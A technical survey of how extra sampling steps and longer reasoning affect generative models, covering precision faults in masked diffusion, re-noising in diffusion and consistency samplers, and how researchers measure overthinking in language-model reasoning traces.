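Since 2⁻²⁴ is about 0.00000006, the cap hardly matters unless π is tiny. Adding steps makes π tiny because leaving the position masked is one of the candidates at every step. With 100 steps, an early step uncovers a given position with a probability of 1 in 100. A token to which the network assigns a probability of 0.1% then has a π of 0.00001, and the cap reduces its chance by less than 1%. With 50,000 steps, π is 0.00000002, and the cap reduces the token's chance by about 95%. The position usually stays masked instead, and a more common token can fill it at the next step. The distortion fades toward the end of the run, when each step is more likely to uncover a position.

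The cap also changes the order in which the sampler uncovers positions, which reduces variety further. *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* (2025) likewise describes the fault as a cutoff on unlikely tokens. In its experiments, deliberately imposing such a cutoff and raising it made perplexity suspiciously low and the text repetitive.

To check the cause, Zheng and colleagues changed only the code that picks tokens and generated passages in 2,048 steps.

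| Arithmetic | Entropy | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 5.66 | 126.11 |
| 64-bit with the 32-bit cap imposed | 5.12 | 28.64 |
| 32-bit | 5.17 | 31.24 |

The comparison used only eight passages for each version, but the differences are very large, and imposing the cap on 64-bit numbers brings back both the low perplexity and the low entropy. This is strong evidence that the cap caused both. In further tests with 64-bit sampling, the masked models had a perplexity of around 100, compared with less than 40 for similar left-to-right models, so the masked models' apparent advantage had come from the fault.

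Extra steps made the text worse here even though perplexity, the usual score, improved. This problem is not inherent to masked diffusion. Zheng and colleagues also built a sampler that first picks which position to uncover and then picks a token for it. Leaving the position masked is no longer an option when the token is picked, so the probabilities do not shrink as they did before, and 32-bit numbers cause no notable trouble. The researchers also got the same trade-off, lower perplexity but less variety, with correct arithmetic and about 1,000 steps by lowering the temperature, which favors likely tokens.

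Later researchers have adopted the correction. *Unifying Autoregressive and Diffusion-Based Sequence Generation* (2025) reports both 32-bit and 64-bit perplexities, and *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) uses 64-bit numbers for all its perplexity tests. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) also matches the entropy of the models it compares, so that a model cannot lower its perplexity just by producing repetitive text.

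## Samplers that add noise back at each step

A deterministic sampler that strays from its path follows a neighboring one to the wrong endpoint, and later steps don't correct the mistake. Many samplers therefore add a little fresh noise at every step and remove it along with some of the old noise. This re-noising can repair earlier mistakes, but each repair relies on the network's prediction, so it also adds some denoiser error.

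### One round of adding and removing noise

At each noise level, the sampler of Karras and colleagues adds fresh noise, then takes one Heun step down to the next level in the schedule. It never adds more noise than the image already contains, so the noise level can rise to at most √2 times its original value, which is the result of combining two equal amounts of independent noise.

Suppose again that the data are single numbers with a standard deviation of 1. At noise level 1, the noisy numbers should have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.414, but earlier errors have left it at 1.6. Adding fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises it to 1.887, where the correct value is 1.732. The exact path back down to level 1 multiplies every number by √(2/3), which gives 1.541. The excess over the correct 1.414 has fallen from 0.186 to 0.126, and another round reduces it to 0.085. The error shrinks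 because the fresh noise has the correct standard deviation however wrong the sample was, so the error becomes a smaller share of the total.

If the network removes slightly too much noise, so that every round leaves the numbers 1% too small, the spread settles at 1.373, about 3% too narrow, whatever its starting value. Making the fresh noise 3% stronger than the level the network is set for would bring the spread back to 1.414.

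Repair is much slower for features that vary much more than the noise. If a feature varies 50 times as much as the noise, one round removes only about 0.04% of an error in its spread. A tiny bias in the network can then build up for thousands of rounds before repair offsets it.

### Lost detail and shifted colors

Karras and colleagues tested this on pictures by adding and removing noise thousands of times at a fixed noise level. The pictures deteriorated with every dataset and network they tried, though in different ways. At noise levels below about 0.2, the colors became oversaturated after around 2,000 rounds, and the pictures later broke down completely. At high noise levels, the pictures became more abstract and lost color. After 10,000 rounds, the CIFAR-10 pictures were mostly black and white, with no recognizable backgrounds.

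These amounts of added noise are extreme. In an ordinary run of 256 steps, the best setting for the ImageNet model raised the noise level by about 16% per step, compared with 41% per round in the endurance test. But ordinary amounts can also make FID worse. With the number of evaluations fixed at 511, FID generally improved as re-noising increased up to some amount, then got worse.

Their sampler divides a chosen total amount of re-noising among the steps, so doubling the number of steps halves the amount at each step. Taking more steps does not by itself increase the total, so the damage in these tests came from replacing too much noise overall.

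Karras and colleagues suspect a mathematical flaw in trained networks. With an ideal denoiser, the arrows from noisy pictures to the guesses at the clean ones all point uphill on a single landscape, where height represents how probable a picture is. Mathematicians call such a field of arrows conservative. The theory behind re-noising relies on this property to guarantee that repeated rounds lead to the right mix of pictures. A trained network only approximates the arrows, and its approximations may not fit any such landscape.

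They saw no such deterioration with analytical denoisers, which compute the ideal guess directly from the training pictures. This is good evidence that the damage comes from the network's errors and not from re-noising alone. It is weaker evidence that the suspected flaw is responsible, because analytical denoisers also lack the network's other errors.

One of those other errors is probably a tendency to remove slightly too much noise. Engineers train denoisers to minimize the average squared error, which favors predictions close to the mean. Karras and colleagues compensated by making the fresh noise 0.3% to 0.7% stronger. This recovered some of the lost detail, and in the endurance test it largely prevented the fading at high noise levels. It did not prevent the oversaturation at low noise levels, so the two problems probably have different causes. To address the oversaturation, they switched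 re-noising off below a certain noise level. They had to search for the best combination of settings separately for each network.

Better training reduced the need for re-noising. On CIFAR-10, re-noising greatly improved older networks' results, but any amount of it made FID worse for the networks Karras and colleagues trained with their improved method. On ImageNet-64, a much more varied dataset with a thousand categories, some re-noising still helped their best network, which reached an FID of 1.36. The best amount was about half what an older network needed.

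This fits the break-even rule if the CIFAR-10 network made very little error for re-noising to correct. Karras and colleagues suggest that varied datasets continue to benefit from re-noising. That is plausible, but they compared only two datasets, and the ImageNet network was also much larger than the CIFAR-10 network and had a different design.

### A peak in a 2026 image model

The 2022 experiments varied the amount of noise but kept the number of steps fixed. Esteves and Makadia (2026), in *Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules*, varied the number of steps and found a clear best value. They fitted the sequence of noise levels to each image's balance of broad shapes and fine detail, which let them skip levels too high or too low to be useful. During generation, a small additional model predicts that balance from the label. They compared this method with Simpler Diffusion, an existing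 model with the same network design and a standard schedule.

Both models add fresh noise at every step. A setting between 0 and 1, usually 0.3, controls how strong that noise is. The scores below are for their larger network on 128×128 ImageNet images.

| Steps | FID, fitted schedule, setting 0.3 | FID, fitted schedule, setting 0.5 | FID, standard schedule, setting 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5.50 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
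| 64 | 2.34 | 5.88 | 6.27 |
| 128 | 1.33 | 2.99 | 2.96 |
| 160 | 1.30 | not tested | not tested |
| 256 | 1.46 | 1.58 | 1.61 |
| 512 | 1.85 | 1.28 | 1.30 |
| 1,024 | not tested | not tested | 1.33 |
| 4,096 | not tested | not tested | 1.43 |

With the fitted schedule and the usual setting, FID worsened by 42% between 160 and 512 steps, far more than it usually varies between runs. The standard schedule also had a best step count, but it was higher, and quality declined more gently beyond it. The fitted schedule therefore probably did not create the problem, although it made the problem appear after fewer steps. Generation was also about three times as fast with 160 steps as with 512.

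Esteves and Makadia attribute the decline to a loss of diversity. They saw no loss of quality in the pictures, and they report that recall fell while precision did not change significantly. Precision is the share of generated pictures that resemble some real picture. Recall is the share of real pictures that resemble some generated one, so low recall suggests that the model is missing part of the variety in the data.

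Lost diversity is a reasonable explanation for a rise in FID without visible damage, but the precision and recall scores support it only weakly. Between 160 and 512 steps, recall fell from 0.642 to 0.637, but precision fell further, from 0.731 to 0.721. The standard model's scores fit the explanation slightly better. Between 512 and 4,096 steps, its recall fell from 0.646 to 0.643 while its precision rose from 0.728 to 0.733. All of these changes are tiny, and the scores could not establish the explanation alone.

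In their next experiment, they raised the noise setting from 0.3 to 0.5, expecting stronger noise to restore some variety. Quality no longer declined within the tested range, and at 512 steps FID reached 1.28, slightly better than the previous best. But results with few steps were much worse, and the same change made the standard model significantly worse.

The stronger setting may have postponed the decline rather than cured it. When the sampler moves from one noise level to a lower one, the strength of the fresh noise is proportional to

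(lower level)^(1 − g) × (higher level)^g

where g is the setting. If the noise falls by 10% in a step, raising g from 0.3 to 0.5 makes the fresh noise about 2% stronger. If it falls by only 1%, the difference is about 0.2%. As the steps get shorter the two levels converge, so with enough steps both settings amount to the same sampler and should give the same FID. At 512 steps, one setting gives 1.85 and rising, and the other gives 1.28. Unless the first curve comes back down, the second will eventually have to rise to meet it.

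The columns in the table also fit this pattern, since each score at a setting of 0.5 is close to the score at 0.3 with about half as many steps. The extra noise at moderate step counts may be a truncation error that happens to cancel a denoiser error, as can happen with Euler's method. Esteves and Makadia did not test the stronger setting beyond 512 steps, and runs with 1,024 and 2,048 steps would help test this explanation.

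Karras and colleagues had to limit how much of the old noise the sampler replaced, but they also found that making the fresh noise slightly stronger than the network expected helped, as it did in 2026. A network that removes slightly too much noise would explain both results. Replacing more noise would repeat the error, while slightly stronger noise would offset it. Neither group has tested whether the two effects have the same cause.

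### Are stronger models more susceptible?

Esteves and Makadia also trained text-to-image models on a dataset much larger than ImageNet, and FID began to worsen at fewer steps than for the ImageNet models. With the fitted schedule, FID was best at 96 steps (7.08) and rose to 7.83 at 256. With the standard schedule, it was best at 160 steps (7.56) and rose to 7.85 at 256. They conjecture that stronger models are more susceptible to damage from very high step counts. They also note that among their ImageNet models, the decline was clearest for the larger network at the lowest resolution, which combines the most computation with the easiest task.

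This is a conjecture, and an obvious alternative is that at least part of the decline comes from the measure. The text-to-image models differed from the ImageNet models in training data and task, and the researchers scored them against COCO, one of the collections on which Lee and Pak saw FID get worse with more steps while the pictures generally improved on another score. In the new experiment, sFID, a related score that takes more account of where things are in the picture, kept improving, from 15.2 at 80 steps to 13.9 at 256.

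The theory does not clearly support the conjecture either. A stronger model makes smaller mistakes, so an additional round has less to repair, but each round should also add less error. The break-even point comes sooner only if the benefit of a round shrinks faster than the error it adds, and nobody has measured that here. A proper test would train models of several sizes on the same data and compare them at the same step counts, using several scores.

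### Jumping to a clean picture and starting again

Consistency models rely much more heavily on re-noising. They learn to predict the particular clean picture at the end of a path, even from pure noise, where an ordinary diffusion network's prediction is a blur. Engineers train a consistency model to give the same output at neighboring points on a path, either by copying an existing diffusion model or by learning directly from pictures. It can then generate a picture with a single network evaluation.

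The first jump is the hardest because it starts from pure noise. To improve the resulting picture, the sampler adds back a smaller amount of noise and jumps to a clean picture again. The added noise hides fine details but leaves the broad composition visible, so the second jump can redo the details. The sampler can repeat this at lower and lower noise levels.

Two jumps are usually much better than one, but the benefit of more is less clear. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Of Consistency Model With Multistep Sampling Under General Data Assumptions*, proved upper bounds on the error. A second jump roughly halves the bound when the model is very accurate, but their analysis shows no clear gain from further jumps. In earlier experiments they cite, quality levelled off after two jumps rather than declining.

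Sabour, Fidler and Kreis (2025) go further in *Align Your Flow*, arguing that the performance of consistency models "inevitably degrades" as jumps are added. They explain that an imperfect jump leaves the picture slightly unlike real ones. After re-noising, it is slightly unlike the noisy pictures the network saw in training, so the next jump starts from a worse input and the errors compound.

They prove that this can happen with data from a bell curve. A noise level t now runs from 0 to 1, and a noisy sample is a mixture of t parts noise and 1 − t parts data. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 0.5, a common choice in training image models. An ideal consistency model always produces a spread of 0.5. The flawed model in their proof produces a slightly larger one, and the excess is proportional to the noise level. If it is 0.1 from pure noise, each jump gives

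new spread = (0.5 + 0.1t) × √[(t² + (1 − t)²s²) / (t² + 0.25(1 − t)²)]

where s is the spread after the previous jump. The first factor contains the new error. The square root carries over the old one, and it equals 1 if the previous spread was correct. At high noise levels the noise dominates both halves of the fraction, so little of the old error survives. At low noise levels nearly all of it does.

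The middle column below gives the final spread when the noise levels are evenly spaced, as in the proof. The last column is the same except that the model's excess is proportional to the square of the noise level (0.1t² instead of 0.1t). The correct spread is 0.5.

| Jumps | Excess proportional to t | Excess proportional to t² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.574 | 0.548 |
| 4 | 0.576 | 0.533 |
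| 8 | 0.584 | 0.526 |
| 16 | 0.601 | 0.523 |

In the middle column, two jumps are best, as Sabour and colleagues also found for data with this spread, and 16 jumps are no better than one. Near the end of the run, each jump adds an error proportional to t, but the fraction of the existing error it removes is proportional to t², so when t is small it adds more error than it removes. In the last column, the added error shrinks as fast as the fraction removed, and every increase in the number of jumps shown in the table improves the result.

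The theorem shows that for any level of accuracy short of perfection, some consistency model produces worse output beyond a certain number of evenly spaced jumps. It does not show that this happens with every imperfect model or every schedule, so "inevitably" overstates the result. The experiments are better evidence about actual image models. On 512 by 512 pixel ImageNet images, the FID of consistency models got worse after only a few jumps.

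Sabour and colleagues instead propose a flow map, a network that can move directly from any noise level to any other, so it does not have to produce a finished picture and then add noise back. On ImageNet-64, the FID of their flow map improved from 2.98 with one step to 1.25 with two, 1.15 with four and 1.12 with eight. The flow map gives up some one-step quality, since a leading consistency model scored 2.44 with one step. The flow-map scores also come from the best settings found for guidance and added noise, so the sampler may still add some noise back. Still, the results suggest that the decline comes largely from how consistency models use their steps.

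### What an error bound can establish

In October 2026, Spagnoletti, Haji-Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Iterating Consistency Models*, separated the repair of old errors from the addition of new ones. They measure error by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the generated samples to turn them into a set of real ones. For each jump,

new distance ≤ q × old distance + E

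Here q is the factor by which re-noising and an ideal jump multiply an inherited difference. When q is below 1, the difference shrinks, which is called contraction. E is a limit on the error the trained network adds in one jump. Over a whole run, the starting distance is multiplied by every q, but each jump's E is multiplied only by the q of the jumps that follow it, so late errors have few jumps left in which to shrink.

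For data with a single, sufficiently sharp peak,

q = 1 / √(1 + mt²)

where t is the noise level, now with the picture at full strength, and m is larger when the data are more tightly concentrated. With m at 0.8, q is 0.35 at a noise level of 3, 0.75 at a level of 1 and 0.97 at a level of 0.3. The limit on new error also falls as the noise level falls. A good schedule therefore begins with high noise, to shrink the starting error, and ends with low noise, to add little of its own. For more complicated data, the guaranteed q can be above 1 at low noise levels, and the bound then promises no improvement from a jump there.

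Spagnoletti and colleagues warn that this formula's bound alone does not imply that there is a best finite number of jumps, or that taking more makes the output worse. An upper bound only limits how large the error can be, so it can rise while the actual error, which may be far below it, falls. In one example with two jumps, the bound from Spagnoletti and colleagues is 0.175 and the one from Chen and colleagues is 0.766 for the same sampler. Since both are valid, the larger one overstates the true error at least fourfold.

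Showing real deterioration requires calculating or measuring the error itself, as Spagnoletti and colleagues do for bell-curve data. The bound is exact if the network's only fault is a shift in the mean and the starting spread is correct. As the noise level decreases from jump to jump, the true error first falls and then rises. This happens because q approaches 1 faster than E approaches zero, so the low-noise jumps remove almost none of the existing error but still add a little.

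Fresh noise shrinks errors in the spread faster than the bound's rate. When the noise level is repeated, an inherited error eventually shrinks by a factor of q² per jump rather than q. If the starting sample is too wide and the network makes its output too narrow, the two errors partly cancel, but the bound adds them. In the example from Sabour and colleagues, the errors don't cancel because every jump makes the output too wide.

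Spagnoletti and colleagues also measured contraction and one-jump error in two trained models, one derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and one trained on faces. In both, re-noising followed by a jump shrank differences between samples by an amount that closely matched the formula. The best-fitting m was about 0.8 for the Stable Diffusion model and 0.5 for the face model, consistent with separate estimates from the data. For the Stable Diffusion model, they combined the two measurements into an upper bound on the error after a single jump. On new data, the bound was above the measured error and rose and fell with it as the noise level changed. This supports the description of one jump, but finding when a longer run stops improving would require measuring the error after each jump.

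## What counts as overthinking

Researchers can score the picture that a consistency model produces after each jump, but a reasoning trace usually has no final answer to score until it ends. To judge whether a model reasoned for too long, researchers need to know what it would have answered if it had stopped earlier.

A model overthinks when it continues reasoning after reaching a right answer. This is called verbose overthinking if the final answer is still right, in which case the extra tokens only waste compute, and harmful overthinking if the final answer is wrong.

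### Cutting a trace short

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues used a prefix test to separate verbose from harmful overthinking. They let a model write its full trace, split it into steps at the line breaks, and cut it before the first step and after every step. The part of the trace before a cut is a prefix. To each prefix they added the line "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of an answer box, which forced the model to answer at once. They then found the first prefix that gave the right answer. If the full trace also ended in the right answer, everything after that prefix counts as verbose overthinking. If it ended in a wrong answer, the trace counts as harmful overthinking.

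They tested five open models that reason about pictures on six benchmarks of diagrams, photographs and mathematical figures. They also tested the language models Qwen3 and InternS1 on AIME 2025 and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The last column below gives the accuracy with ideal stopping, where the model always stops at the first prefix that gives the right answer.

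| Model and benchmark | No reasoning | Full trace | Ideal stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualMind-VLM, AI2D (diagrams) | 82.9% | 83.3% | 87.2% |
| R1-VL, MathVerse (figures) | 26.2% | 52.8% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

The paper's abstract puts the gain from ideal stopping at up to 21%, but its results include larger ones, such as 23.3 points for R1-VL on the benchmark MathVision and 33.4 for Qwen3 on AIME 2025. (The AIME samples may have been very small. A score of 58.3% is not a whole number of the test's 30 problems, but it is seven out of 12.)

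These gains equal the rate of harmful overthinking, because ideal stopping corrects exactly the traces that ended wrong after an earlier prefix had given the right answer. They are therefore not separate evidence of harm. Ideal stopping also requires the answer key, which a system in use does not have, so the gains are an upper bound, like the 75% that Kaya and colleagues calculated for their image classifier. When the researchers stopped the models without using the key, accuracy usually fell. Answering with no reasoning was worse in every row of the table, and stopping once the answer had stayed the same for a few steps also lowered accuracy.

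### A solver that only guesses

Suppose a solver guesses afresh at each of ten checkpoints, and each guess is right half the time. The tenth guess is its final answer, so it ends right in 50% of cases. The chance that all ten guesses are wrong is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so the solver is right at least once in about 99.9% of cases. The prefix test counts the 49.9-percentage-point difference as harmful overthinking, even though the solver is as accurate at the last checkpoint as at the first.

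If each guess is right with probability p and there are n checkpoints,

harmful share = (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

The first term is the share of wrong final answers, and the second is the share of cases in which every guess was wrong.

| Chance that a guess is right | 2 checkpoints | 5 checkpoints | 10 checkpoints | 30 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 31% | 55% | 86% |
| 20% | 16% | 47% | 69% | 80% |
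| 50% | 25% | 47% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 16% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With enough checkpoints, nearly every wrong final answer counts as harmful overthinking. Dividing a trace into more steps can therefore increase the measured harm. R1-VL's traces on MathVision averaged 45 steps.

The same weakness leads to overestimates of verbose overthinking. A solver that is right half the time gets its first right answer at about the second checkpoint, so the eight that follow look wasted. Caldarella and colleagues counted about five steps per question as wasted for DualMind-VLM, which was built to decide when a question needs reasoning, and at least 15 for R1-VL. Some of those steps may have turned a lucky answer into a reliable one.

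Prefixes cut at neighboring line breaks are almost identical, so a real model's answers from them probably tend to agree, and 45 cuts amount to far fewer than 45 independent guesses. But from some partial traces, a model's answer is close to a coin flip. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, had two small models complete partly written solutions to mathematics problems four times each. Where the results were mixed, Bulut ran four more attempts. In 55 of these 148 cases, three to five of the eight attempts were correct.

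### The reply from free-form questions

Caldarella and colleagues considered the objection that answers just fluctuate at random. A random answer is more likely to be right when there are few options, so chance should produce at least as much harmful overthinking on multiple-choice questions as on free-form ones. But among questions answered correctly at some cut in the reasoning, the share with harmful overthinking was lower for multiple-choice questions (0.11) than for free-form ones (0.24).

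This is good evidence against blind guessing, and so are the AIME results. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 30 blind guesses would include the right one only about 3% of the time. Qwen3 reached the right answer on nearly every problem, and it first did so after about 30 steps on average.

But a model can waver between answers without guessing blindly. If it has narrowed a free-form question down to two candidates, it is as likely to be correct as the solver that is right half the time.

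The two groups also contained different questions. DualMind-VLM was right on 81% of VMCBench, a multiple-choice benchmark, with traces of about six steps. On MathVerse, a harder mathematics benchmark, it was right on 50%, with traces of about 20 steps. If the free-form questions were generally harder, they would have had more wrong final answers and more cuts, either of which would raise the harmful share by chance alone. Given enough checkpoints, guessers that are right 89% and 76% of the time would produce the reported 0.11 and 0.24, respectively.

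The reply therefore addresses the crudest version of the objection but not the more plausible one, that models waver among a few candidates. A fairer test would give a model the same questions in both formats. Caldarella and colleagues also varied the random seed, the wording of the forced ending and the model that extracts the answers. Ranking the questions by how early a right answer appeared gave much the same order each time. This does not rule out guessing either, because a model that guessed with better odds on some questions than on others would show the same consistency.

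The text of the failed traces gives more direct support. For 4,842 harmful cases, the researchers gave another AI model the last correct prefix and the full trace, and asked it to identify what went wrong after that prefix. It mostly labeled the errors as faulty logic or a misreading of the picture. Arithmetic was not the most common label for any model on any benchmark. In one case that looks like a real loss, a model correctly answered six to a question about bricks, then wrongly decided that two were missing on the right side and changed its answer to five. However, the judging model had to choose one of three kinds of error even when a case was ambiguous, and it had no option to say that the earlier prefix was right by luck. Its labels therefore cannot show how many of the 4,842 cases were real losses.

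### Many answers at each cut

Requiring more than one right answer can reduce the effect of luck. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes answering correctly at one checkpoint from staying correct at every later one. A weaker requirement would also help. If the ten-checkpoint guesser had to be right three times in a row before a question counted as solved, the harmful share would fall from 49.9% to 23%. With five in a row, it would fall below 5%.

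Researchers can also let the model continue many times from the same cut and record how often it reaches the correct answer. For the guesser, that share would be close to 50% at every cut before the final guess, so no step would look harmful. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 128 continuations per cut (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for the trace). With that many, sampling error is only about four percentage points, so a sharp drop is unlikely to be noise. The paper reports sharp drops even in traces that reached the correct answer. On AIME 2024, they occurred in 18% of the correct traces from Qwen3-32B and 41% of those from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. In one trace from another model, the chance of success fell when the model tried an inequality that led nowhere, and recovered when it identified a symmetry in the problem.

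The same experiments show that a model can reach the right answer by luck. In 20% of the correct traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the chance of success stayed near zero until the very end. Bachmann and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to guessing.

A handful of continuations is too few to estimate the chance of success. As Bulut points out, if the true chance is 50%, at least three out of four continuations will be right 31% of the time. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) used 200 continuations at each token or sentence, with two 8-billion-parameter models and 100 multiple-choice questions. Most of the apparent swings between neighboring steps were sampling noise, but at a few points the likely answer changed abruptly.

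In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) classify failures by sampling 16 continuations every 16 tokens and checking whether the right answer is the most common one. If it led earlier but not at the end, the model had moved away from it. If it still led at the end but the model's actual answer was wrong, they call the failure a stochastic miss. The prefix test can count both as harmful overthinking. Some sampling error remains even with 16 continuations. If a model were equally likely to give the right answer or one particular wrong answer, the right answer would trail about 40% of the time.

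*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports that when a model's reasoning is cut off partway and the model continues afresh from that point, a right answer is more likely to reappear than a wrong one. A guesser that is right 80% of the time would show the same pattern, so this result does not rule out chance.

Even a real drop does not show that the model should have stopped. The chance of reaching the right answer from a given cut is an average over everything the model might write next. If half of the possible next steps would raise that chance to 70% and the other half would lower it to 30%, it is 50% before the step. A drop in one trace is therefore balanced by rises in others that the model could have written from the same point. To show that continuing hurts on average, researchers would have to show that, at the same cut, the model is more likely to be right if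 it answers now than if it continues. For the guesser, both chances are 50%.

Verbose overthinking is easier to establish, because researchers can alter the later steps and see whether the answer changes. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) located the point in each trace at which gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, could already give its final answer, then corrupted numbers in the trace on AIME 2025 problems. At a corruption level of 20%, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs if the changes came before that point, and in 95% if they came after it. After that point, the model often questioned or rechecked its answer, but this rarely affected the result. The experiment provides little evidence about harmful overthinking, because it starts from the point at which the final answer is already available.

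### Ranking answers by length

Researchers can also compare short and long traces for the same question without cutting any of them. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, drew 20 traces per question from four open models. They used three 30-problem mathematics competitions and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. They left out traces that hit the length limit, since these are often stuck in a loop. The table gives the average accuracy on the three competitions.

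| Model | Shortest trace | Random trace | Longest trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

In mathematics, the shortest trace scored 2.2 to 15.7 points higher than a random one. On GPQA Diamond its advantage was at most four points, and R1-670B did slightly worse with the shortest trace than with a random one. Hassid and colleagues report that the longest trace scored 5.4 to 18.8 points below a random one across all the benchmarks. The smallest loss was on GPQA Diamond. In the table, the average losses in mathematics range from 12.2 to 19.3 points.

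The shortest trace is not always the best. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) ranked ten answers to each question by length, using two 1.5-billion-parameter models and two mathematics benchmarks. In three of the four model-benchmark combinations, accuracy peaked at the second or fourth shortest answer and then declined. In the other, the shortest answer was the most accurate. According to *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length made little difference on easy or very hard questions. On questions that a model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of the correct traces.

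Whatever their cause, these results are a good reason to prefer a short trace when there are several traces to choose from. They do not show that the long traces would have been right if the model had stopped sooner.

### Why failing attempts run long

Muennighoff and colleagues suspected that their long traces were long because the model had made mistakes and backtracked. When an approach fails, the model may try another, and each attempt adds tokens.

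Suppose 60% of a model's traces for a question start with a good approach, take about 3,000 tokens and are right 90% of the time. The other 40% start with a bad approach, take about 10,000 tokens and are right 20% of the time. A random trace is right 62% of the time. Among 20 traces, the shortest almost certainly started with the good approach and the longest with the bad one, so their accuracies are about 90% and 20%. The extra tokens may still have helped the longer traces. If those traces would have been right only 5% of the time at 3,000 tokens, the additional reasoning quadrupled their accuracy.

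Hassid and colleagues found signs of such searching. On the mathematics problems, wrong traces from LN-Super-49B averaged 269 words and phrases such as "wait" and "however", compared with 106 in right ones. Wrong traces usually had more of them even among traces of similar length. This is consistent with an unsuccessful search, but a model that found a correct answer and then abandoned it would produce the same pattern. On the hardest third of GPQA Diamond, right traces were no shorter than wrong ones.

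Comparisons between traces from different questions are also confounded by difficulty. Hard questions tend to produce both long traces and wrong answers, so longer traces can be wrong more often even if extra reasoning helps. The numbers below are invented.

| | Shorter trace | Longer trace |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 2,000 tokens, 94% right | 4,000 tokens, 96% right |
| Hard question | 8,000 tokens, 30% right | 16,000 tokens, 40% right |

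The longer trace is better on both questions, but the pooled results would show accuracy above 90% for traces under 5,000 tokens and at most 40% for longer ones.

Su and colleagues found that wrong answers on the MATH benchmark averaged over 6,000 tokens and right ones under 3,000. Problem difficulty probably explains much of that gap. The limit of about 8,000 tokens may also explain some of it, since a trace cut off before giving an answer would be both very long and counted as wrong.

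Problem difficulty alone can often predict whether a solution is correct. Bulut analyzed 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and, without reading the solutions or the questions, scored each solution only by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. Given one right and one wrong solution, the right one scored higher about 87% of the time, with ties counted as half.

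Researchers can control for differences between questions by comparing traces for the same question. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) generated 16 traces per question and subtracted the question's average length from each trace's length before testing for a correlation with accuracy. Hassid and colleagues do much the same by ranking traces within each question. Neither method controls for whether a trace started well or badly.

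### Setting the length in advance

To find out whether more reasoning lowers accuracy, researchers have to vary the amount of reasoning themselves and compare accuracy on the same questions. They can request more reasoning with a token target or an effort setting, or force it by replacing the end-of-reasoning marker with "Wait". Hard questions and bad starts are then equally likely at every budget, so a reliable difference in average accuracy must come from what the researchers changed.

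Comparisons between token budgets need enough attempts at each budget. Bulut restarted problems from scratch with budgets of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, and uses "overthinking" for cases in which a larger budget solved fewer problems. For the model Gemma-4 E4B, the success rate fell at least once on 18 of 40 problems. But the model had only four attempts at each problem per budget. If the true success rate were 50% at every budget, the next larger budget would look worse 36% of the time by chance.

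A reliable difference may not be due to length alone. A request for more reasoning can change how a model approaches a problem, and the model may not use the requested amount. Placing "Wait" after a finished answer also hints that the answer is wrong, so the model may abandon it because of the hint. A drop in accuracy after forced reasoning does not show that traces that run long without intervention would have been better if shorter.

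Combining studies can obscure these differences. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) states that accuracy rises and then falls with reasoning length, and cites both a ranking study by Su and colleagues and a study by Gema and colleagues that varied the reasoning budget. A ranking can show accuracy falling with length simply because failed attempts tend to be longer. That cannot explain a drop in accuracy when researchers raise the budget on the same questions.

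## What happens to accuracy when reasoning is lengthened

When researchers force a small reasoning model to continue past where it would have stopped, its accuracy tends to rise a little and then fall a long way. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, tested three models with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, each trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Whenever a model was about to end its reasoning, they inserted "Wait" instead, as Muennighoff and colleagues had done. They did this once, twice or more on GSM8K, AIME 2024 and MATH-500, a set of 500 problems harder than GSM8K's.

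On GSM8K, the smallest model stopped by itself after 385 tokens on average and was right 82.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 87.3% when the insertions brought the average to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. The test has 1,320 questions, so the model gained about 67 right answers and then lost about 224. Both changes are far too large to be chance. Ghosal and colleagues report that accuracy rose and then fell for every model on every test. However, they capped the trace to get lengths below a model's natural stopping point, so a rise in that range shows only that cutting the reasoning short lowers accuracy.

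Using the same number of tokens for separate attempts gave much better results. About 40 ordinary traces of 385 tokens fit into a budget of 16,000. A majority vote among such traces was 10.1 points more accurate than one ordinary trace. Its accuracy was therefore about 92%, 22 points above the single forced trace. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of voting, because it uses the point where "Wait" was least accurate. The best result with "Wait" took only 1,100 tokens, enough for two or three ordinary traces and hardly enough for a vote. Still, in all the tests, the accuracy of voting held steady or improved as the budget grew, while that of forced reasoning eventually fell.

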